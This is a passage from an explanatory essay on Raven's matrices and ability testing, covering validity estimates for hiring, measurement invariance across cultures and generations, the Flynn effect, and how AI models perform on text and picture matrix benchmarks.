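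The usual formula for the third step is

corrected correlation = U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees'. With r = .36 and U = 1.5, it gives .50, close to Hunter's figure.

Sackett and colleagues object mainly to the value of U. In about 80 percent of the studies, the people tested already had the job, and their employers had hired them without using the test scores. The employers had used other methods, such as interviews, which correlate only moderately with ability. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the ability test itself, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60 percent of that among all applicants. It is 90 percent if the employer hires the top 30 percent on a measure that correlates .50 with ability. U is then 1.11, and the formula gives .39 instead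 of .50.

Some researchers had also estimated U from hiring rates, as if employers had selected people on test scores alone. Figures from 174 American colleges and universities suggest that this method can overestimate U. On average they offered places to 62 percent of applicants, which would imply a U of 1.54 for the SAT admissions test, but the actual average was 1.2.

Because most studies lacked the information for a sound correction, Sackett and colleagues corrected only for the unreliability of the ratings:

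| Studies | Number | Raw | Corrected for unreliable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US battery, older studies, all jobs | 515 | .25 | .32 |
| US battery, newer studies, all jobs | 264 | .21 | .27 |
| Europe | 93 | .29 | .40 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | .22 | .28 |

The average, weighted by sample size, was .31. With the old corrections, the European and British figures had been .62 and .48.

Newer data give an even lower estimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The raw correlation was .16, rising to .22 after correction for unreliable ratings and, in the studies of applicants, for range restriction.

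Suppose an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on an ability test. If test scores correlate .51 with job performance, the average new employee would perform 0.71 standard deviations above the average applicant. The gain would be 0.43 standard deviations if the correlation is .31, and 0.31 if it is .22.

### The critics' replies

Several psychologists think the new estimates are too low. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023), doubts that employers rarely selected on ability before the studies began. He quotes a 2010 paper, co-written by Sackett, that called cognitive ability "the workhorse of employee selection". He also objects that the new estimate doesn't account for job complexity. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the advice not to correct studies of current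 employees.

In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), Sackett and colleagues answer that severe range restriction in studies of current employees is possible but uncommon. They cite a 1984 review in which ability correlated .34 with performance among current employees, .30 when employers tested applicants but ignored the scores, and .26 when they used the scores to hire. We would expect this order if using the test to hire narrows the range most.

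Their reply also suggests that .31 is a little too low. Other researchers who went back to the reports behind Hunter's analysis found less restriction than he had, but still some. Sackett and colleagues adjust those figures and get a U of about 1.16, which would raise the estimate for the older American studies from .32 to .37. The true average for the twentieth-century studies is therefore probably somewhat above .31, but .51 is very hard to defend.

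Cucina and Hayes argue in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023) that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance, and that ability matters largely because it helps people acquire job knowledge. They point out that ability predicts how well people shoot a handgun better than it predicts ratings of their overall work. Correcting for disagreement between supervisors doesn't make the ratings accurate, because two supervisors may both overrate a likeable worker. Sackett and colleagues accept that their estimates apply only to ratings, and that ability may matter more for learning a job or for its technical parts.

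For performance in training, Hunter's method gives a correlation of .56 in the same American studies. This is probably also too high, since the newer studies of training found almost no range restriction. If the correction again used a U of 1.5, removing it would lower the correlation to about .41, which is still higher than the one for job performance. A large correction is more plausible for military studies, because the armed forces had used ability scores to select the trainees.

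The dispute affects hiring policy. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A Critical Review of the Use of Cognitive Ability Testing for Selection*, argue that relying heavily on ability tests early in graduate recruitment can worsen social inequality, and that the evidence no longer justifies it. They want employers to give the tests less weight now and eventually find alternatives. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, defend continuing to use the tests in hiring and admissions.

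### Does fluid ability predict better than knowledge?

Most of the evidence suggests that crystallized ability predicts learning and work better than fluid ability does, even though fluid ability is the broad ability closest to g and depends least on schooling. In 2011 Postlethwaite combined 132 studies of high school and college students, and Peng and colleagues report that fluid ability correlated .26 with academic performance, compared with .36 for crystallized ability. He found the same order for training and job performance. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* reports that, in Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, tests of job knowledge also predicted performance better than general ability did, at .40 compared with .31.

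The comparison is not entirely fair because, as Peng and colleagues object, Postlethwaite's crystallized measures included reading and calculation, which are themselves close to school achievement. Ackerman adds that no test item is purely process or purely content. He concludes that the limited data favour tests of knowledge for predicting academic success, but the question remains open after nearly 120 years of intelligence testing.

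There are good reasons to expect knowledge to predict school and job performance better than fluid ability does. A student who already understands fractions has a head start in algebra, and an electrician who knows the wiring rules can use them on the first day. Knowledge also reflects past effort, interest and teaching, which tend to continue. Cattell's investment theory also supports this expectation if fluid ability affects grades only by helping people acquire knowledge. In that case, if fluid ability correlates .60 with knowledge and knowledge correlates .60 with grades, fluid ability will correlate only .36 with grades (.60 × .60).

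A purer measure of reasoning can therefore be a worse predictor of performance outside the test. It may also underestimate people such as an experienced worker of sixty, who may score lower on matrices than a graduate of twenty-five but know far more about the job.

Matrix scores may predict schoolwork partly because they reflect learning during the test as well as reasoning. Ren, Schweizer and colleagues (2015), in *The Prediction of Students’ Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence*, gave two reasoning tests to 2,277 secondary school students. They separated the item-position effect, which they interpreted as learning during the test, from differences between students that stayed constant across items. The learning component predicted mathematics and verbal performance better than the constant component did, but it may partly reflect difficulty if the later items were harder.

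### Causes, individuals and other test-takers

These correlations don't show that fluid ability causes success. Good schools could raise both matrix scores and grades, and fluid ability and achievement can also influence each other, as in mutualism. In the studies that tested people more than once, Peng and colleagues found that fluid ability predicted later reading and mathematics after allowing for earlier achievement. Reading and mathematics also predicted later fluid ability after allowing for earlier fluid ability.

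Matrix scores also can't predict one person's future with much precision. Even if scores correlated at .5 with an outcome, 95 percent of people with an IQ of 115 would fall between about the 12th and 99th percentiles of that outcome. Pearson, which publishes Raven's matrices, warns against interpreting scores in isolation when giving career advice, because interests, motivation and circumstances matter too.

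The correlations also depend on the other abilities that high scorers usually have. People who solve matrices well can usually also learn a new procedure and follow a long explanation, and those abilities may be what helps them at work. An applicant who has memorized leaked answers can get the same score without having those abilities. The abilities might also not go together in some test-takers, such as AI systems, so researchers would have to establish separately what their scores predict.

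## Do the matrices measure the same thing across cultures and generations?

Because Raven's matrices contain no words, psychologists have used them to compare people who grew up in different countries, or in the same country fifty years apart. These comparisons assume that a score reflects the same ability in every group. Researchers can partly test this assumption, and the results often cast doubt on it.

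### From culture-free to culture-fair

Translation can make a vocabulary test easier or harder, because a common word in one language may be rare in another. Gonthier explains that many psychologists expected matrix scores not to depend on culture, because the tests use language only in the instructions and the drawings consist of simple shapes, such as triangles, that look the same everywhere.

Cattell first called his own wordless test "culture-free" and later "culture-fair", a weaker and more defensible claim. No test can be free of culture, since even a puzzle without words requires people to treat marks on paper as symbols and choose one of several options. A culture-fair test only has to rely on things that all the test-takers have had about the same chance to learn, so its fairness depends on which groups are compared. A matrix test may be fair to teenagers in London and Vienna but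 unfair to teenagers who have never been to school.

Removing words from a test can even make it less fair. Gonthier describes a study in which Ugandan students approached verbal tests much as English students did but had great difficulty copying designs with blocks. Translation can adapt the questions in a verbal test but not the layout of a puzzle. Familiarity with a task can also favour a non-Western group. In one study, Māori men scored almost one standard deviation above Western controls on a block test, which Gonthier attributes to a similar Māori art form.

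### When equal ability gives unequal scores

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in every group compared. People of equal ability then have the same chance of solving an item, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose that two groups reason equally well, but only one grew up with comics, timetables and other grids that people read row by row. In the Rasch model, unfamiliarity with such grids might add one unit to an item's difficulty. Someone whose ability matches the item's original difficulty would then solve it 27 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. With 20 such items, the group unfamiliar with grids would score 4.6 points lower on average (20 × .23). If raw scores have a standard deviation of 8, unfamiliarity alone would produce a gap of about 9 IQ points.

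Factor analysts usually write the relation between an item and an ability as

item score = intercept + loading × ability + error

and check whether its parts are equal across groups. Fuchs (2025), in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, lists four levels of invariance:

- Configural: the same items depend on the same factors.
- Metric: the loadings are also equal.
- Scalar: the intercepts are also equal.
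- Strict: the amount of error is equal too.

In the example, unfamiliarity lowers the intercepts of the items with rules along the rows, so scalar invariance fails. Comparing average ability requires scalar invariance, because without it a difference in scores can come from the intercepts.

### How to find a biased item

An item shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of solving it. A lower success rate in one group is not enough to show this, because that group may have lower ability. Researchers therefore compare people with similar total scores. The results for one item might look like this:

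| Total score | First group solves the item | Second group solves the item |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 30% | 18% |
| 30–39 | 50% | 33% |
| 40–49 | 75% | 60% |

At every level, the odds of solving the item (the share who succeed divided by the share who fail) are about twice as high in the first group. On the Rasch scale, the item is about 0.7 units harder for the second group than its results on the rest of the test would predict.

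The same thing can happen between generations. Fuchs gives an example from the Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts, in which more people could define "terminate" after the film *The Terminator* came out. Scores on that item rose, presumably without any improvement in verbal ability.

### Why the order of difficulty is not enough

John Raven defends the matrices with evidence that different groups find much the same items hard. In the British data of 1979, he calculated the difficulty of each item separately for children from eight social classes, and the correlations between the classes' item difficulties ranged from .95 to .99. The correlations were at least .98 among four ethnic groups in one American school district, and .97 between British and Chinese children. He concluded that the test "measures the same thing" in each of the American groups.

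These figures are good evidence that the test is not meaningless to any of these children. If some of them had guessed at random, the items would not have kept the same order of difficulty. But a correlation does not change if every item becomes harder by the same amount. Suppose five items have Rasch difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in one group, and −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in another. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties is 1, yet people with an ability of 0 solve 2.5 items on average in the first group and only 1.7 in the second.

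Item difficulties can also correlate highly across cultures when single items have shifted, because the easiest and hardest matrices are so far apart. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 units, and culture shifts each item up or down at random by about half a unit, the correlation is still .97. A shift of half a unit is enough to raise the chance of success on an item from 50 to 62 percent.

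Tests for differential item functioning can detect these uneven shifts but not the uniform one. If every item is equally harder for one group, matching people on total score pairs people who differ in ability, and no single item stands out. Standard tests of invariance have the same limitation, so researchers also need evidence from outside the test, such as whether practice with the format reduces the gap. Gonthier cites a study of teenagers in Ghana whose matrix scores came fairly close to those of an English sample only after they had spent considerable time getting used to the test.

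Raven also points out that matrix scores predict school achievement about equally well in different American ethnic groups. In his graphs, the lines relating matrix scores to achievement have similar slopes but start at different heights, so average achievement differs between groups even among children with the same matrix score. This could reflect bias in the matrices, or differences in schooling and language that affect only the achievement tests.

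### What a matrix takes for granted

Gonthier's review shows how culture could affect the steps that Carpenter and colleagues identified in solving a matrix. People normally scan a matrix from left to right, which makes it easier to see a rule such as "the third cell is the sum of the first two." Readers of Arabic and Hebrew tend to scan pictures from right to left, so some testers in Arabic-speaking countries have reversed the items.

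Language could matter too, because people match figures mainly by name. The Himba language of Namibia had no words for circles, squares or triangles when researchers studied it. A person without these names can still see the shapes but may find it harder to keep track of them. One researcher filmed children in Central Africa talking quietly to themselves, often in a mixture of English and their own language, while they solved Raven's matrices. Speakers of some Mayan and Tamil languages treat mirror images as identical, even after being told to distinguish them, so they might miss a rule that depends on reflection.

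The grid itself is a convention that people learn. Among Zinacantec Maya in Mexico, the use of grid-like patterns in weaving is related to schooling. Gonthier also cites research in which people without schooling did worse on visual and spatial tests than schooled people from the same culture, and the gap was sometimes larger than on verbal tests. This makes it hard to argue that a test avoids the effects of schooling just because it contains no school subjects.

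Gonthier's review explains how culture could affect scores better than it establishes how much it does, and he acknowledges that there are no data on the weight of each influence. Many of his examples come from small studies of remote groups, and some of the most striking involve block tests, not matrices. He expects the effects to be smaller, but not absent, between ethnic groups that share a country and a language.

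### The dispute over African samples

The lack of proven invariance matters most in comparisons of whole countries. The psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published tables of national IQs, with much of the data from Raven's tests, and reported very low averages for sub-Saharan Africa. According to Gonthier, Wicherts and colleagues found that Lynn and Vanhanen seemed to have left out some higher-scoring African samples without justification. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a school for disabled children in Spain.

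Wicherts and colleagues agreed that African samples score lower on average than Western ones, but found that the matrices had lower loadings on general ability (g) in African samples and weaker correlations with related tests. They also found signs that the items did not all measure one ability, and little support for measurement invariance.

Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the samples Wicherts and colleagues had included were unrepresentative elites. This concern is reasonable where many children do not go to school, because students are the easiest to test. But the reply is about how low the average score is, and even perfectly representative samples would not show that the scores measure the same ability in Lagos as in London.

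### Rising scores

Comparisons between generations raise the same problem, and the differences are very large. The rise in average intelligence test scores over time is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand. Simply Psychology's *The Flynn Effect* reports his 1984 finding that Americans had gained 13.8 IQ points in 46 years, or 3 points per decade.

In 1987 Flynn extended the work to 14 countries and found gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation. Some of his best data came from armies, which gave the same test to large numbers of young men year after year. Dutch servicemen gained about 20 points on a version of Raven's matrices between 1952 and 1982.

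Raven's norms for the Advanced form (APM) show a gain of this size. The median British 20-year-old solved 9 of the 36 main items in 1962 and 22 in 1992. By then, a score of 9 was at the 5th percentile, equivalent to an IQ of 75. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the 1992 norms for this age come from 58 people in one Scottish town, who completed the test at home in their own time.

Between 1958 and 1967, the average matrix scores of Belgian conscripts rose steadily while their vocabulary scores barely changed. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, a meta-analysis of 271 samples with almost four million people, found average gains of 4.1 IQ points per decade on fluid tests and 2.1 on crystallized tests. The gains had slowed in recent decades.

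For the Standard form (SPM) alone, *Seventy years, 1000 samples, and 300,000 SPM scores* (Wongupparaj and colleagues, 2023) estimates a gain of 2.2 points per decade across 72 countries, with larger gains in middle-income countries. This is far below the Dutch figure, possibly because the study related average scores to the year of publication across very different samples. If later studies included more people from low-scoring countries, the estimate would understate the gains within each country.

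The Flynn effect also complicates the study of ageing. Raven found that people born in 1922 scored about the same at 70 as others born that year had scored at 20. He took this to mean that later generations had overtaken older people, who had not themselves declined. However, the 70-year-olds were survivors who agreed to take part, and they had no time limit. They had also lived through whatever raised everyone's scores, which could have offset a real decline.

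### Slowing and reversal

In some countries scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review reporting falls in seven European countries. Fuchs notes that verbal, numerical and spatial scores in Denmark fell by about 3 points per decade around the turn of the century.

These declines do not necessarily involve matrix reasoning. The Norwegian army has used the same three tests since 1954: figure matrices, word similarities and arithmetic. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the matrices accounted for most of the rise up to 1993, while words and arithmetic accounted for most of the later fall. Neither trend reflected a change in the general factor. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions outdated vocabulary in the word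 test and people's growing reliance on digital tools for arithmetic as likely causes of the fall.

Results from German-speaking countries conflict even for fluid ability. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found a decline in figural reasoning, which Fuchs puts at 4.7 points per decade. Fuchs compared four samples of German speakers, 1,223 people in all, who took the SPM between 2001 and 2024, and found that scores rose by 4.0 points per decade overall. Scores were flat until 2011, then rose at a rate of 11 points per decade between 2018 and 2024.

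Both studies report measurement invariance. Fuchs first had to drop the 30 items that at least 90 percent of people solved. For the remaining 30, a standard index of fit fell by .003 when he required strict invariance, well within the usual limit of .01. He suggests that the two tests measure different parts of fluid ability, which may have changed in opposite directions.

A simpler explanation is that the samples differed. Fuchs recruited the 2024 group through flyers and social media and did not pay them, so people who enjoy puzzles may have been more likely to volunteer. He matched them to the 2001 sample on age, sex and education, but people with the same education can still differ in interest or ability. Invariance, which means that a test works the same way in two samples, does not show that either sample represents the population.

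Other score trends lack measurement invariance. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five intelligence tests and found that invariance did not hold between generations, so the gains were not simply increases in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Fuchs describes an apparent fall in French scores that became a rise once researchers allowed for items whose difficulty had changed. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes, estimates trends for different abilities at between −1.1 and +3.0 points per decade, but notes that limited invariance makes them hard to interpret.

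### Why did matrix scores rise?

Genetic change is an unlikely cause of the changes in scores. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991, including brothers. If scores had changed because of immigration or a shift in which families were having children, the trend should not have appeared among brothers, who have the same parents. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* reports that, after statistical adjustments, the trends within families fully matched those across families. This suggests an environmental cause but does not identify which part of the environment is responsible.

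Flynn calculated that longer education could explain only 1 of the 20 points that Dutch servicemen gained. Raven adds that matrix norms differ little between countries where children start school at different ages. Both arguments concern the amount of schooling, but its content may matter more.

Flynn later argued that modern education had given people "scientific spectacles", the habit of classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. When asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone with this habit says that both are mammals, while someone without it may reply that people use dogs to hunt rabbits. The habit helps people solve matrices because the figures have no practical use.

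In 2013 the psychologists Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum found evidence for a similar idea by comparing archived answers to individual Raven's items from people born around 1940 and around 1990. The later generation was better at matching figures that look different but play the same role in the pattern, as horizontal lines and horizontal curves may. Rules that depend on this kind of matching, which Carpenter and colleagues had found to be hard for test-takers, had become easier to find.

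Fox and Mitchum also found that the test was not invariant across generations. Among people with the same total score, those from the earlier generation had typically found more rules than their scores suggested. Fox and Mitchum's explanation fits the large gains on matrices and small gains on vocabulary. But if people have learned to look for abstract roles, the items are less new to them than to their grandparents, and solving them may take less fluid ability.

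Familiarity with tests and diagrams probably also contributed to the rise in scores. But people usually gain only about 6 IQ points from taking the same test twice, much less than the Dutch servicemen gained. Raven also doubts that computer games and icons explain the rise, because scores on verbal reasoning tests increased too.

Better nutrition and health may have contributed to the rise in scores. Raven notes that height and birth weight increased over the same period. Flynn replied that the Dutch famine of 1944 had left no visible dip in later test scores. A brief famine is a poor test of what decades of better food might do, but it is not obvious why nutrition alone would raise matrix scores so much more than vocabulary scores.

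### What a difference in averages allows one to conclude

A group that scores higher than another on the same matrices solved more of those puzzles on that occasion. Concluding that it has more fluid ability also requires representative samples and good evidence of invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. Even then, the averages do not show what caused the difference.

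Differences in matrix scores between groups do not show a genetic difference in ability. Gonthier explains that some researchers have argued for genetic differences between ethnic groups on the premise that matrices are culture-fair, which the evidence does not support. The Flynn effect also weakens the argument, because the Dutch gained 20 points in one generation, which is too little time for much genetic change. Raven observes that most of the "low" norms from countries such as Brazil, Turkey and Malaysia are above the British norms of 1938. Whatever raised British scores could therefore also explain differences between countries today.

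Gonthier thinks that average total scores are of no use to cognitive psychologists, and that researchers should find out which step of the solution causes difficulty. For example, eye tracking could show whether people read a matrix by row, and a naming task whether they separate its figures. Raven is right that a gap in scores still deserves an explanation, and these methods could help provide one.

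Changing averages also make individual scores inaccurate when they are based on old norms. If scores rise by 3 points per decade, a test with norms from twenty years ago overstates a person's IQ by about 6 points, so someone who would get 68 on current norms gets 74. In the United States, this error can affect whether a defendant is executed, because the Supreme Court has barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, and an IQ of about 70 is the usual threshold. Flynn objected that a defendant's life could depend on which test they happened to take.

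## How do AI systems perform on matrix tests, and what do their scores show?

Researchers now give matrix tests to AI systems as well as people, which makes it even harder to know whether equal scores reflect equal ability. A system may receive the puzzle as an image or as text, may have seen thousands of similar puzzles in training, and can sometimes find the answer without using the matrix. In 2025, leading models did fairly well on matrices written as text and badly on matrices shown as pictures. By late 2026, the strongest systems could also solve picture matrices, at least in a small test that let them write and run programs.

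### Generated matrices and a shortcut

Neural networks need far more training examples than Raven's tests contain. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind released Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a large set of computer-made puzzles for training and testing networks. In 2019 Chi Zhang and colleagues released another, called RAVEN. Each RAVEN item has eight answer options and uses one of seven layouts, which range from a single figure in the centre of each cell to a grid of up to nine figures. Rules control features such as the figures' shape, size and colour.

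A network trained on thousands of matrices generated by one program may solve new ones by a learned routine rather than by anything like fluid ability, so a good score is not necessarily evidence of that ability.

RAVEN's options also had a flaw that Zorowitz and colleagues warned of in tests for people. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, explain that the program made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. Suppose we write a figure's shape, size and colour as three digits, and the right answer is 317. The eight options might be

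317, 417, 617, 327, 347, 311, 315, 316

Six of the answer choices start with 3, six have 1 in the middle, and five end in 7. Anyone who picks the most common value of each feature gets the correct answer, 317, without seeing the matrix. A network is likely to find this shortcut because training rewards whatever raises the score.

A repaired version from 2021, I-RAVEN, builds the options by repeated splitting:

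1. Start with the right answer, 317, and add a copy with a wrong shape: 317, 717.
2. Copy both with a wrong size: 317, 717, 327, 727.
3. Copy all four with a wrong colour: 317, 717, 327, 727, 315, 715, 325, 725.

Each value now appears in exactly four of the eight options, so a network can no longer find the answer by picking the most common values. To check a test for this kind of shortcut, researchers can train a network on the options alone. If it gets more than about one item in eight right, the options contain clues to the answer.

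### Turning figures into digits

Early language models, which learn by predicting text, could not take pictures as input. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues got around this by rewriting matrices as digits. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe how they replaced each figure with a list of its features. In the earlier example with stars and dots, we could write 5 for a star, 6 for a hexagon and 7 for a crescent, followed by the number of dots:

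| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 1 | 6 2 | 7 3 |
| 6 1 | 7 2 | 5 3 |
| 7 1 | 5 2 | ? |

The answer is 6 3, a hexagon with three dots. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem, and that its successor, GPT-4, did even better.

The digits preserve the rules but remove much of the work of solving a drawn matrix. Someone looking at the drawing has to separate the dots from the shapes and decide which differences matter, and overlapping figures were the largest source of difficulty in Preuß and Preckel's study of people. GPT-3, like the programs of 1990, worked from descriptions that someone else had prepared. Its score shows that it could find rules among the features it was given, but doesn't show whether it could have identified those features in a drawing.

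Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded in 2024 by testing models on altered problems. For example, if ABCD changes to ABCE, then IJKL should change to IJKM, and someone who understands why should also be able to solve the problem in an invented alphabet with the letters in a new order. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, report that the GPT models Lewis and Mitchell tested, up to GPT-4, were much less robust than people across three kinds of reasoning task. Webb and colleagues replied that solving problems in an invented alphabet also requires careful counting of positions, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code.

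Both sides are partly right. A model can work out the analogy and still give a wrong answer because it miscounts positions in the alphabet. But people could solve the altered problems without a computer, so the original scores overstated how similar GPT-3 and GPT-4 were to people.

Newer models do much better on at least some simple patterns. Pinier and colleagues gave people and models sequences such as ABCDDCBA with one item missing, using icons for people and words for models. The 25 people got 82 percent right. Eight open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, averaged 41 percent. Three closed models from 2025 scored between 99 and 100 percent.

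The study also compared which patterns were hard for people and for the models. The open model Llama-3.3-70B scored 82 percent, almost exactly the human average, but its accuracy across the eight kinds of pattern correlated only .27 with people's. For Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 80.5 percent, the correlation was .71. With only eight patterns, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance. The comparison is still useful because two test-takers can reach the same total by solving different items.

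### Longer rows and uncertain figures

I-RAVEN-X, from October 2025, makes text matrices harder by using rows of ten cells instead of three and features with up to 1,000 possible values instead of ten. Under the addition rule, the solver has to notice that the last number in a row is the sum of the nine before it.

Camposampiero and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows the percentage of whole items each model got right, and the percentage of features governed by addition or subtraction:

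| Model | Type | Items, I-RAVEN | Items, I-RAVEN-X | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Ordinary | 85.0 | 74.2 | 45.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 93.2 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 8.4 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 92.6 | 80.6 | 86.1 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 80.6 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 65.8 |

Average arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3 to 4.4 percent for the ordinary models and from 80.5 to 63.0 percent for the reasoning models. The researchers conclude that reasoning models generalize much better.

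The reasoning models' lead is probably smaller than it looks, because they chose from eight options, while the ordinary models seem to have produced the missing values without seeing any. In a balanced set of options, each feature has only two values, so a guess gets an arithmetic feature right half the time. If the reasoning models guessed whenever they could not work out the rule, their score of 63 percent means that they worked it out for only about 26 percent of these features (.26 + .74 × .5 = .63), which is still better than the ordinary models' 4.4 percent.

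The scores for whole items are also flattering. Each item has three features, and a program picks one of four rules at random for each, except that shape never follows the arithmetic rule. Suppose a model solves every other rule and never solves an arithmetic one:

- In 9 of 16 items, neither size nor colour follows the arithmetic rule, and the model is right.
- In 6 of 16, one of them does. Two options remain, and the model is right half the time.
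- In 1 of 16, both do. Four options remain, and the model is right a quarter of the time.

The total is 76.6 percent, which matches GPT-4's score. A model can therefore get three-quarters of the items right while being almost unable to apply one of the four rules.

The researchers also imitated some of the difficulties of seeing. They added ten irrelevant features to each cell, like a patterned background, which lowered o3-mini's score on its medium setting from 81 to 70 percent and DeepSeek R1's from 83 to 77. When they instead made the values uncertain, so that a cell might contain a 7 with a probability of .6 and a 6 or an 8 with a probability of .2 each, o3-mini scored 76 percent and R1 scored 63. With both changes, the models scored 17 and 23 percent, not far above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

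### Text and pictures

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested ten models from 2025 on 140 picture matrices from RAVEN and 200 text matrices that the researchers generated themselves. They first released the study, called NeuroCognition, in March 2026 and have since revised it.

Each cell of a text item contains a string of letters, digits or symbols, with one rule for the rows and another for the columns. For example, the strings might get longer along each row, while every string in a column starts with a digit. The models answered once by choosing from eight options and once by writing their own string, which counted as correct if it satisfied all the rules.

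The table gives the proportion correct. The models' picture scores are averages of their published scores on the seven layouts:

| | Pictures | Text, choosing | Text, composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .81 | .43 | .44 |
| GPT-5 | .28 | .54 | .605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .22 | .56 | .385 |
| Grok 4 Fast | .10 | .69 | .555 |

The best model on pictures, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored .49. GPT-5 solved 5 of the 20 items with a single figure in each cell and 1 of the 20 items whose cells have a left and a right part. These items still had RAVEN's flawed options, so a model that could see the options clearly and compare them could have answered nearly every item by the shortcut, but none came close.

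People scored much higher on the pictures than on the text. But their picture score comes from the original RAVEN paper, while their text scores come from nine people who answered 15 items in each format. With so few people, the true average for choosing an answer could be between about .30 and .56, so GPT-5 may not be better than people even on text.

The text items also use different puzzles from the picture items, so people may have done worse on them because of the rules rather than because they were text. A rule about the number of vowels in a string requires tedious counting, unlike a rule about the size of a triangle. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both sets measure fluid ability because it does not depend on the medium, but that doesn't follow, because the rules differ too. The comparison would be much cleaner if everyone had solved the same matrices in both forms, which is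 possible with digit matrices.

The models' scores also depended on whether they wrote the answer or chose it from a list, whereas people's averages were nearly the same in both formats. GPT-5 solved 13 more text items when it wrote the answer, even though guessing helps only in multiple choice. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more when it chose from a list. When the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in four models, accuracy on the multiple-choice text items rose, perhaps because the reasoning had led the models to wrong options.

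The models' written reasoning contained three kinds of error:

- They described figures or patterns that were not there.
- They proposed an elaborate rule where a simple one applied. On one text item, Gemini 3 Pro tried to find a progression in the lengths of the strings, but the rule concerned the kinds of character.
- They came close to the right rule and composed a string that broke it. GPT-5 decided that one cell needed six vowels and wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has six. The actual rule required five lowercase vowels, and the string has four.

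The first kind is a failure to read the item, and the other two are failures of reasoning. But a model's written steps don't reliably show how it reached its answer. Shah and colleagues cite research in which the steps justified an answer the model had already reached, or left out what had determined the answer.

Hints about which patterns to look for made no significant difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the models are weak at abstract reasoning itself. That is plausible for the text items, but on the picture items the problem could also be perception, because a model that can't tell which triangle is bigger can't use a hint about size.

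### The stronger systems of late 2026

Newer systems score higher. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct a program. For each puzzle, an agent received a picture and an instruction and had 30 minutes to write a program that drew a video of the solution. The benchmark had 100 kinds of puzzle, including one kind of matrix, with five examples of each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the maximum score of 1.000 on the matrices, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got .935.

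Five items are too few to show near-perfect ability, since a system that solves 75 percent of such items will get all five right about one time in four. The result is still very different from GPT-5's .28, but the agents used tools and worked on different puzzles, so we can't attribute the whole difference to better models.

The agents seem to avoid the problem with pictures by using programs to measure them. In one series puzzle, Claude's program measured three circles as 21, 39 and 57 pixels wide, found that each was 18 pixels wider than the last, and looked for an option 75 pixels wide. In effect, it turned the picture into numbers, as Webb's team had done by hand for GPT-3. This works best with flat colours and exact shapes, which computer-made matrices usually have, and would be harder with a photograph of a creased test booklet.

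When code did the measuring, weaker models fell behind mainly in finding rules. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, scored .72 on the benchmark's perception puzzles and .48 on its abstraction puzzles, while GPT-6 Astra scored .94 and .96. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested sixteen models on nine families of generated puzzles. Several models scored highest or nearly highest on the progressive matrices family, which also suggests that matrices are no longer especially hard for AI.

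AI systems' visual perception is still generally unreliable. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities separately, including counting, which many matrices require. For 62 percent of the counting items, none of the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added found the correct answer in any of three attempts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on questions that most people find easy. The benchmark has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries for only 86 percent of the groups. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text.

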